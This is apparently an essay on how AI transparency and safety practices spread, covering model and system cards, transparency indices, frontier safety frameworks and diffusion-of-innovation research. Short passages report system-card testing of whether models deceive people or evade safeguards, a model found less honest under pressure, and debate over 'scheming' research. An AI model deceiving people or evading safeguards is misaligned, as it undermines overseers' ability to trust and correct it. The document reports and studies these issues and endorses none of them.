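Google published model cards for some of its computer vision products in 2019. The following year it released the Model Card Toolkit, free software that helps developers produce them. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) cites the toolkit and notes that larger corporations in particular were using model cards. OpenAI published short model cards for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and credited Mitchell and colleagues with the idea.

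Hugging Face probably did more to spread cards among small developers. Its model card is a text file stored with the model, and the contents fill much of the model's web page, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). If a developer writes nothing, the page is almost bare. The company also provides a guidebook and a form that people can fill in without coding.

Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2019 paper, joined Hugging Face in 2021, after the company had introduced model cards. Staff moving between companies seems to have mattered less for the spread of model cards than for RLHF. Writing a card takes little practical know-how, and anyone can copy the layout of a published one.

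### From model cards to system cards

Meta introduced system cards in 2022, starting with the system that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. A feed depends on several models and on the rules for combining them, so a card about any one model would explain little. A chatbot's behaviour likewise depends on filters and standing instructions as well as on the model. OpenAI used the name for its reports on the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and on GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic called its reports model cards until early 2025, when it switched to "system card" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

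Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, has little in common with the original proposal.

| | Card proposed in 2019 | Anthropic's card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One to two pages | More than 200 pages |
| Subject | One trained model, usually for a single task | One general-purpose model in two versions with different safeguards |
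| Training data | As much detail as on the test data, where possible | A paragraph, mostly about how Anthropic's web crawler behaves |
| Results by group | The main request | About three pages on a test of demographic bias |
| Dangerous capabilities | No section | Tests on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| The model's own conduct | No section | Nearly 50 pages on whether it deceives people, evades safeguards or otherwise misbehaves |
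| Main purpose | Helping people decide whether a model suits their needs | Reporting the tests behind a release and the risk assessments that Anthropic's safety policy and legal obligations call for |

A system card is therefore a thorough re-invention of the model card. Anthropic added subjects that were barely relevant to a smile detector, and it publishes some unflattering results. For example, it reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

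Developers have meanwhile disclosed fewer basic facts about how they build their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-3 gave the model's size, but *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Claude Fable 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the section on training.

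Length has also made system cards harder to use. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, and even a specialist reviewer admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. OpenAI published a short *Safety overview* of its GPT-6 Astra model, with a link to the full card. The overview is closer to the length Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

They had also hoped that cards would let people compare models. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare recent frontier models by turning the companies' reports into trading cards. They found that developers often run different tests, and that even when two companies report the same test, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. A company can therefore publish a lot about its model without making it easier to compare with a competitor's.

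Some companies correct their cards after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The revision clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training the model, and added that finding no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Anthropic corrected several errors in its Fable 5 *System Card* (2026) two days after release, according to the card's change log.

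### What people put in their cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary developers. It covers all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 per cent, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

Liang and colleagues then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

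| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Five in six cards had no section on limitations, and the share with one was falling. Developers who reported test results tended to give overall scores for a whole dataset, so the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted most had hardly spread. A keyword search can miss limitations mentioned elsewhere in a card, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to change these findings.

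Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that 67 per cent of models had one in 2025, about 1.25 million cards in total. The median card was about 238 words long. A few very long cards, including one of 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436.

It is less clear whether the cards' contents have improved. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined 97,940 models and found technical limitations for 17 per cent of them and a safety risk assessment for 10 per cent. The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022, but the methods differ too much to show that nothing changed. The software also probably missed some of the text, because it found no intended use for any model, although many cards have a section on it.

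Studies of smaller samples of cards have found more safety information, but still less than technical information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and how the developers had measured its performance. About 60 per cent mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable, and about 20 per cent discussed how to interpret its workings. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined the cards of 18 popular models. Seventeen cards contained sample code, and twelve had a section on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse.

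### Do cards attract users?

Developers would have a commercial reason to write good model cards if the cards made people more likely to use their models. Liang and colleagues tested this in November 2022. They chose 42 fairly popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models as controls.

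They estimated the effect as

(change in downloads for models given a card) − (change in downloads for control models).

Subtracting the controls' change in downloads removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in the use of AI. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the controls, so the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.2 percentage points). In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent), while the controls' downloads did not change significantly.

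Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, and the three weeks after each upload included the holiday. There were so few models that one or two becoming popular by chance could have produced the second batch's result. The experiment also can't show which part of a card attracts users. If users mainly want sample code and installation instructions, a developer gains nothing commercially by adding a section on limitations.

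### Transparency at the largest companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much information large developers disclose, in cards or elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company a score out of 100, with one point for each item it makes public. The items cover how the company built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
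|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. For the first edition, the researchers looked for information that companies had already published, but for the second, they asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. Public ranking apparently persuaded them to reveal things they had no strong reason to hide.

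The 17-point fall in 2025 has several causes. According to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers added items and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time. Two of these, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each, and without them the average would have been about 46. The researchers gathered the information on six of the thirteen companies themselves because those companies did not submit reports. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

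Some companies also disclosed less than before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the example of AI21 Labs, which reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Of the six companies in all three editions, these two scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. The harder criteria make the average score poor evidence of how much disclosure declined, but they affected every company, so they can't explain why Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost only 2.

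IBM's 95 points show that a company can meet nearly all the criteria, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

Most companies disclose evaluations of what their models can do and what risks they pose. They say much less about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. They also tend to describe their evaluations too briefly for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score is due to the model having already seen the questions.

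### Late and missing cards

Developers have released several prominent models since 2025 without a full card of their own, or before the card was ready.

| Model | What the company published | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A short model card about three weeks after people could use the model | Google regarded the first release as experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No separate system card | OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model |
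| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | A model card about six weeks after release | xAI does not seem to have given one |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | An update to the GPT-5 card | The safety measures were largely the same |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | No card of its own, although GPT-5.4 Thinking had one | OpenAI does not seem to have given one |

These companies decided that particular releases didn't need a card, or didn't need one yet. Even Anthropic, which says it publishes a system card with each major model release, can decide for itself which releases are major. None of the companies stopped publishing cards altogether, so these omissions and delays are not discontinuance in Rogers's sense. For example, xAI published a card for Grok 4.20 in 2026, and OpenAI published a long one for GPT-6 Astra.

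Some of these reasons are better than others. Updating an earlier card makes sense when little has changed, and may help readers find what is new. But OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers readers to both the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for its safety measures, so they may need all three documents to understand one model. Google's reason, that the release was experimental, is weaker because the label does not protect people who are already using the model. The card was meant to help them decide whether the model suited their purpose, but they did not have it for the first three weeks.

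The GPT-5.4 case is harder for outsiders to judge. A "Pro" version usually spends more computing power on each answer, which can make it more capable than the version the company describes in its card. If so, results for the weaker version could understate the risks of the stronger one.

These cases make it hard to say whether a company publishes a card with every release. OpenAI could have a card for every model it calls a frontier model and still have none for a model that millions of people use. Someone measuring adoption would have to decide which releases count before looking for the cards, rather than leave that decision to the companies.

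### Did the form spread faster than the content?

Model cards do well on nearly all of Rogers's attributes. A detailed one took Liang's team only 40 minutes to produce. A developer can try one on a single model without changing the model, and can remove it later. Cards are also public, so a developer can see when a competitor has published one, whereas outsiders cannot inspect a company's filters for pretraining data. A system card takes far more work to produce, but a frontier developer runs many of the tests anyway, for its frontier safety framework or to decide whether a model is ready.

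This visibility mostly applies to the document as a whole. A visitor to Hugging Face immediately notices an empty page, but may not notice that a longer one has no section on limitations. A developer who mainly wants a respectable-looking page can therefore leave out the difficult parts. That would explain why two thirds of models had a card in 2025, while in 2022 fewer than a fifth of cards had a section on limitations.

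The effort each section takes could explain the same pattern. Developers already know how they trained a model, so they can fill in the training section in a few minutes. They may have to run new tests for the evaluation section, and Hugging Face's research found that people considered limitations and intended uses the hardest sections to write. The environmental section suggests that effort matters a great deal, because 85 per cent of the 639 cards that had one in 2022 contained standard text that model-building software seemed to have inserted automatically.

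Making missing content more visible without making it easier to write would be one way to separate the two explanations. Hugging Face could, for instance, show a notice on every page that lacks a section on limitations. If many more developers then wrote one, low visibility must have been part of the problem. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a related approach, in which software nudges data scientists to complete their cards while developing a model.

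*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to write model cards. A developer could use such a tool to fill in every section of a card on Hugging Face with little effort, but a limitations section would then no longer suggest that the developer had looked for limitations.

Frontier developers have filled in much more of the content, at least on dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, perhaps partly because their omissions are easier to notice. Reviewers like Mowshowitz compare each new system card with the last one, and journalists report when a card is late. Nobody reads 1.25 million cards on Hugging Face this way. But the scrutiny of system cards has not persuaded Anthropic to say more about its training data, which would also interest competitors.

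## Which developers adopt first, and do others follow them?

Different companies have gone first with different safety practices. OpenAI released the first language models trained with RLHF, Google the first model cards, Meta the first system cards, and Anthropic the first frontier safety framework. In each case other companies later did something similar, but it is hard to show that they did so because of the first company's example.

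Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had one by March 2025. Nine of those eleven published only after a group of companies had promised governments that they would do so by February 2025. The deadline could explain the spread just as well as Anthropic's example. Studies of doctors have also had difficulty separating the influence of early adopters from other causes, even with far more adopters to observe.

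### Twelve companies in five categories

Rogers's percentages mean little for a dozen developers, because his innovators would amount to 0.3 of a company. The first adopters of RLHF, model cards, system cards and frameworks were four different companies, so his categories also wouldn't help someone promoting a new technique decide where to start. Adoption dates are more informative. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, while Meta took well over a year, and a label such as "early majority" would hide the size of that gap.

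### How frontier safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic has to protect it better against theft and misuse.

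The idea for the frameworks came from METR, a non-profit evaluator, rather than from a developer. METR has also counted the frameworks periodically, starting with its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

| Date | Event | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
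| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks | 3 |
| February 2025 | The deadline for the Seoul promise, at the next summit in Paris | |
| March 2025 | METR updates its comparison | 12 |
| December 2025 | METR updates it again | 12 |

The nine later adopters were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, making twenty in all. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty had published no framework by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

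Three of the six are Chinese. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are not among the twenty. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) does commend several safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. These companies may be responding to their own government more than to Anthropic or OpenAI. Nationality can't fully explain the missing frameworks, because the 2026 index also urges the French developer Mistral to publish one.

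Companies that already had frameworks have kept changing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, with five of them published in 2026. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also found that the first four had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

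### What the later adopters copied

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies that leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
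| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| When and how often to run evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Evaluations that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six frameworks have all nine elements, and Cohere's has only four. The elements that every company included are mostly ones a large software business would have anyway, or that commit it to little. For example, a company can say it intends to set up oversight without deciding who will do it. Fewer companies included the elements that could stop a project or that require demanding tests. Three companies left out capability thresholds, the central idea of a frontier safety framework.

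METR drew up most of this list in 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were almost certain to score well on it. A later adopter would get no credit for a good idea that wasn't on the list. The counts therefore reasonably measure how closely the later frameworks resemble the first three, but not how good they are.

The later adopters also chose different dangers to cover, so they didn't simply copy the leaders' documents. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. The first three companies all cover AI that automates AI research, but only three of the nine later adopters do (Magic, Microsoft and Amazon). Perhaps the others didn't expect to build such a model, or found the danger too speculative.

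In the institute's 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded the frameworks of nine companies. Companies that published a framework earlier received higher grades. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D, while the four companies without a published framework received a D− or an F. Early adopters have had longer to improve their frameworks and may have cared more about the subject from the start. The panel knew which company it was grading, so reputation could also have influenced the grades.

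A well-written safety framework may also have little effect on what a company does. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025) lists xAI as having substantially implemented its framework, based on xAI's own answers to a survey. The 2026 index found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a release decision.

### Doctors and a new antibiotic

The best-known evidence that adopters influence one another comes from medicine. In November 1953 the drug company Lederle launched tetracycline, an antibiotic with fewer side effects than its competitors. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how it spread among 125 general practitioners in four small cities in Illinois. They used prescription records to find when each doctor first prescribed it, whereas the Iowa study had relied on farmers' memories. They also asked doctors which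 colleagues they discussed medicine with and which they went to for advice, so they could map the network among the doctors, which Ryan and Gross had not done for the farmers.

Granovetter (1973) reports in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that doctors named more often by colleagues were substantially earlier to adopt tetracycline. He contrasts this with Rogers's early view that the first adopters are often misfits. Many researchers took the tetracycline study, published in 1966 as *Medical Innovation*, as proof that new practices spread through personal influence.

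Lederle had meanwhile been advertising heavily. It budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, or about two a week, and also sent salesmen to visit doctors. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalysed the data to see whether this advertising affected adoption. They had complete information on 121 of the doctors, of whom 105 adopted within 17 months.

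When Van den Bulte and Lilien left marketing out, personal influence seemed strong. The odds of adopting in a given month were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure to colleagues who had adopted as for a doctor with none. They then added the number of pages of advertising that Lederle and its competitors had bought in three medical magazines. Lederle's advertising had a clear effect, but the effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant on any of their four measures and was slightly negative on two.

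They illustrate the mistake with an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When it starts to rain, people in a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time. An observer who didn't notice the rain might think they were copying one another.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. The advertising figure is the same for every doctor in a given month, and it rose along with the number of adopters, so the effects of advertising and colleagues are hard to separate. The model also treats hearing about a drug and being persuaded to use it as a single step. In the original interviews, 52 per cent of doctors said they first learned of tetracycline from a salesman and 10 per cent from a colleague. As their last source before adopting it, 5 per cent named a salesman and 28 per cent a colleague. Iowa farmers had described salesmen and neighbours in much the same way. The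 question is still debated, and a different statistical model of the same data does find an effect of the network. But even Burt (1987), who was looking for how doctors influenced each other, concluded in *Social Contagion and Innovation* that influence was not the main reason the drug spread.

Influence may matter more when an innovation is risky and its results are slow to appear. A doctor who prescribed tetracycline for an infection could soon see whether it worked. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) examines a drug for a chronic and sometimes fatal viral infection, whose long-term benefits were uncertain. Of 185 doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, 65 adopted it within 17 months. Even after accounting for sales visits to each doctor and anything that affected all doctors in a given month, the study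 found that doctors were more likely to adopt the drug after colleagues in their network had done so, especially if those colleagues prescribed it often.

The strength of peer influence on adoption varies. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, estimates that influence between doctors added about 11 per cent to the effect of marketing.

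Most AI safety techniques resemble the second drug more than tetracycline, since their benefits are uncertain and may take years to show. This resemblance is a reason to expect developers to watch one another closely, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Outside influence and imitation

The marketing researcher Frank Bass put both kinds of influence into one equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on sales of eleven products. If *F* is the share of the population that has adopted, then

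d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*).

The first bracket is the share that has yet to adopt, and the second is the rate at which that group adopts. The number *p* measures influence from outside the group of adopters, such as advertising, laws or news, and doesn't change as more adopt. Imitation is measured by *q*, and its effect grows with *F*. If *p* is zero, the equation becomes Mansfield's model, in which adoption can never start because there is nobody to imitate.

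Suppose there are twelve developers, with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5 per year. These values are invented, and the table uses *p* + *qF* as each remaining developer's chance of adopting within the next year.

| Companies that have adopted | *F* | Chance for each of the others | Expected adoptions in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
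| 9 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 1.4 |

Now suppose that the companies ignore one another, but new laws, summits and accidents raise each company's chance of adopting from 0.10 to 0.225, then to 0.35 and 0.475. The expected number of adoptions at each stage is the same as if the companies were copying each other, so no one could tell from the adoption dates alone which was happening.

Researchers can look for imitation among doctors because doctors know different people and receive different numbers of sales visits. They can compare doctors in the same month who have had the same number of visits. If those with more colleagues who have already adopted are more likely to adopt, imitation is a plausible explanation. Frontier developers vary much less in what they are exposed to. They read the same papers, deal with many of the same governments and learn of a competitor's new policy on the day it comes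 out.

The small number of companies also makes imitation hard to detect, even if outside influence is known to be constant. Suppose that three of the twelve companies have adopted, and two more do so in the following year. The probability of exactly two adoptions among the remaining nine is 31 per cent with the invented values and 17 per cent with no imitation (*q* = 0). Two adoptions are therefore less than twice as likely with imitation as without it, so seeing them is only weak evidence of imitation.

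Fitting the equation to a short series of dates can also produce misleading estimates. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* shows that in realistic marketing cases the usual method can underestimate *p* by 20 per cent and overestimate *q* by 30 per cent. The errors are larger when there are few data points and adoption is far from complete. A researcher who fitted the model to AI developers would therefore tend to overestimate imitation.

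*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the model for small populations, in which companies adopt one at a time and at random. Each adoption raises the rate for every other company by *q* divided by the number of other companies. With twelve companies and *q* = 0.5, a single adoption adds about 0.045. This version handles chance more realistically, but it still can't distinguish imitation from responses to a shared event.

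By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had a framework, so *F* was 0.6. With the invented values, each of the other eight would have had a 40 per cent chance of publishing one within a year. The probability that none of them would do so in the next nine months is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent, but METR's count did not change between March and December. A rush before the deadline and no change after it look more like the effect of the deadline than of steady imitation. However, a lower value of *q* would fit better, and the last eight companies may have been the least willing.

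### Can opinion leaders change what people do?

Experiments avoid the umbrella problem because researchers can randomly choose who is exposed to an opinion leader. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviews 24 such trials for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. Researchers typically asked health workers which colleagues they respected, then recruited those colleagues to promote a practice already supported by evidence, often through small classes or informal teaching.

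In the 18 trials that reported usable results, compliance with the recommended practice rose by a median of 10.8 percentage points compared with the control groups, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points. The median increase would raise the share of patients receiving the right treatment from 50 per cent, for example, to about 61 per cent. Many of the trials combined opinion leaders with other measures, but the median was about 9 points in trials that used opinion leaders alone and compared them with no intervention.

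Flodgren and colleagues have only moderate confidence in these figures, because most trials had a moderate or high risk of bias. They could not tell whether patients became healthier. Few trials described what the opinion leaders did, so *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 reviews on changing medical practice, questions how useful the finding is for anyone trying to repeat the effect.

Among twelve AI developers, 10.8 percentage points would be about 1.3 companies. The comparison is loose because doctors in a hospital are colleagues, while AI developers are competitors. The trials also tested people recruited to persuade others, which differs from a company adopting a technique for its own reasons and happening to be noticed.

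### Who leads opinion among AI developers?

No published study appears to have asked AI developers whose example they follow, so the evidence consists mostly of who did what, and when.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the obvious candidates for opinion leaders. They published the first three safety frameworks and were the first three to publish language models trained with RLHF. ChatGPT's success is the best example of one company's product changing what others wanted to build. It is less clear that these companies also lead opinion on safety measures that customers don't notice. Later adopters' frameworks resemble theirs, but that could be because the companies all drew on METR's ideas rather than copying one another.

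Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have sometimes led larger companies. Small open models made DPO popular in the autumn of 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 the following year. Engineers can examine and rerun an open recipe, so it may persuade them more than a competitor's announcement. This influence seems limited to training methods. Of the companies best known for open models, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had not published a framework for others to follow.

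Staff who changed employers probably mattered a great deal to the spread of RLHF, since people from the original research went on to work on it at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They were less necessary for frameworks, which anyone can read. Their role isn't quite what Rogers meant by opinion leadership, because they can build a technique at their new company as well as set an example.

Outside organisations can reach several competitors at once. METR says it suggested the idea of frameworks, offers example drafts to developers and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The industry also has its own body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The frameworks of these six companies include an average of 8.8 of the nine elements on METR's list, compared with 6.0 for the other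 six companies. The forum may have spread good practice among its members, but they were also large, rich and already interested in the subject when they founded or joined it.

The influence of individual researchers is the hardest to assess. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's early work on RLHF and later founded the research centre from which METR grew, so he was connected to two of the practices that spread most widely. But one career can't show how much individual researchers matter in general, and it is easy to pick out an influential person after an idea has succeeded.

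Researchers could learn more by using Coleman, Katz and Menzel's method and asking engineers at each developer whose advice they sought before their last few decisions about safety techniques. Asking people how influential they are would not be enough. Iyengar and colleagues used both approaches with doctors, and found only a weak correlation between how far doctors considered themselves opinion leaders and how often their colleagues named them.

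## Why do safety researchers and production engineers find it hard to persuade each other?

Engineers are more likely to try a tool if they have seen colleagues use it, and safety researchers are often not their colleagues. The two groups also want different evidence. A researcher may regard a result on a small model as a good reason to act, while an engineer wants to know whether the technique will work on a far larger model without delaying the release.

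Production engineers build, train and run the models and products that a company releases. No published study appears to have followed them and safety researchers as they tried to persuade each other. The closest evidence comes from programmers deciding whether to use security tools and from developers who build products on other companies' models.

### People who differ only in what they know

In a 1970 article, Rogers and Dilip Bhowmik called similarity between two people who communicate homophily, and difference heterophily. People tend to choose to talk to others like themselves, and usually understand them better. But if two people know exactly the same things about an innovation, neither can tell the other anything new about it.

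Rogers says the ideal pair would be alike in education, status and everything else except their knowledge of the innovation. Such pairs are uncommon because people who know a lot about innovations also tend to have more education and higher status. In an earlier edition of his book, Rogers says that empathy can make up for difference, and that people often seek advice from someone slightly, but not much, more competent than themselves.

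The health worker in Peru was far from this ideal. She explained germs to women who had no reason to believe in them. One asked how germs could survive in water that would drown a person, and whether they were fish. The health worker was middle class by village standards and did better with women of similar status. Poorer women thought she had come to snoop for dirt.

Bhowmik (1972), in *Differences in Heterophily and Communication Integration Between Modern and Traditional Indian Villages*, tested some of these ideas on 680 farmers in eight villages. As he had predicted, farmers differed more from the people they asked for information than from their friends, on at least some attributes. But the data supported only two of his six hypotheses. He also cites a study in which Canadian strawberry growers came close to forming the ideal pair, seeking information from people who differed from them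 in innovativeness but shared their ethnic origin.

Similarity seems to matter more when the subject is sensitive. In another study that Bhowmik cites, women looking for an abortionist asked friends of their own age and status, and avoided parents, teachers and employers. An engineer who has doubts about her own team's model may likewise ask a friend rather than the company's safety team.

### How different are the two groups?

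Safety researchers and engineers at frontier developers are alike in many ways, live in the same few cities and often know each other. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends or partners working in the same office or at a frontier developer. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at frontier developers. These ties should make communication easier, though many of the friends may be safety researchers rather than engineers.

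Safety researchers and production engineers differ in their goals. Many safety researchers entered the field because they feared that AI would severely disrupt or destroy humanity, perhaps within a decade. A production engineer may share that fear, but she also has to release a working product on schedule.

Both groups are in a hurry, which affects the evidence researchers produce. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years at the frontier. Many researchers therefore post their results on the internet forum LessWrong, where they get detailed comments quickly. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they were too busy, didn't know how to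 write machine learning papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

That last reason is a problem if researchers want strangers to adopt their techniques. Engineers may never hear of the work if they don't read the forum, and may not trust it if they do. Krueger has written that some unsupported claims on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

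The groups can also disagree about what words imply. Safety researchers call a model "scheming" if it secretly pursues its own goals. Critics of this research have compared it to ape-language studies from fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. An engineer who agrees with these critics might accept every measurement in a paper on scheming and still reject its conclusion.

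Unequal access to models and computers also divides the groups. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. No university can afford that many, so outside researchers mostly study smaller models or use the finished products. Some employees of AI developers say they have little more access than academics do.

Transformer relies mainly on interviews with researchers, so it shows their side better than the engineers'. Its main funder is also one of the largest funders of safety research, which gives the outlet little reason to exaggerate the field's faults.

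### What engineers object to

Engineers have good reasons to be wary of techniques that nobody has tried at scale. Rathi and Radford, for example, tested token filtering only on small models. Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Small experiments exaggerated the alignment tax of RLHF, and another technique could work well on a small model but fail on a large one. An engineer at a frontier developer may be the first person able to test a technique at scale, and her schedule suffers if it fails.

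The best survey of engineers' objections is *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, by Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025). They interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that others have trained, then surveyed 86 more. The developers' difficulties were mostly practical, and few doubted that safety mattered. Between 78 and 97 per cent rated each of eight safety concerns, such as biased output and leaks of private data, as very or extremely important.

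| Difficulty | Share of developers who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is hard to see how models work | 87% |
| There are too few benchmarks and measures of safety | 85% |
| The methods for dealing with safety are unreliable | 84% |
| It is unclear what safety policies require | 79% |
| There is too little money or time | 74% |
| Safety comes at the expense of performance | 64% |

The alignment tax was the least widely shared of the eleven difficulties in the survey, and 14 per cent of developers said it wasn't a problem. More of them worried that they couldn't tell whether a safety method worked. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one interviewee said. If frontier engineers feel the same way, researchers may persuade more of them by convincingly measuring a technique's benefits than by slightly reducing its alignment tax.

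The survey may overstate these complaints, because the developers were responding to a list of difficulties and people tend to agree with statements put to them. Nearly half had only one or two years' experience of deep learning, and few worked on systems whose failure could kill someone. Frontier developers have far more money than those surveyed, but they too lack an agreed measure of when a model is safe enough.

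### What researchers object to

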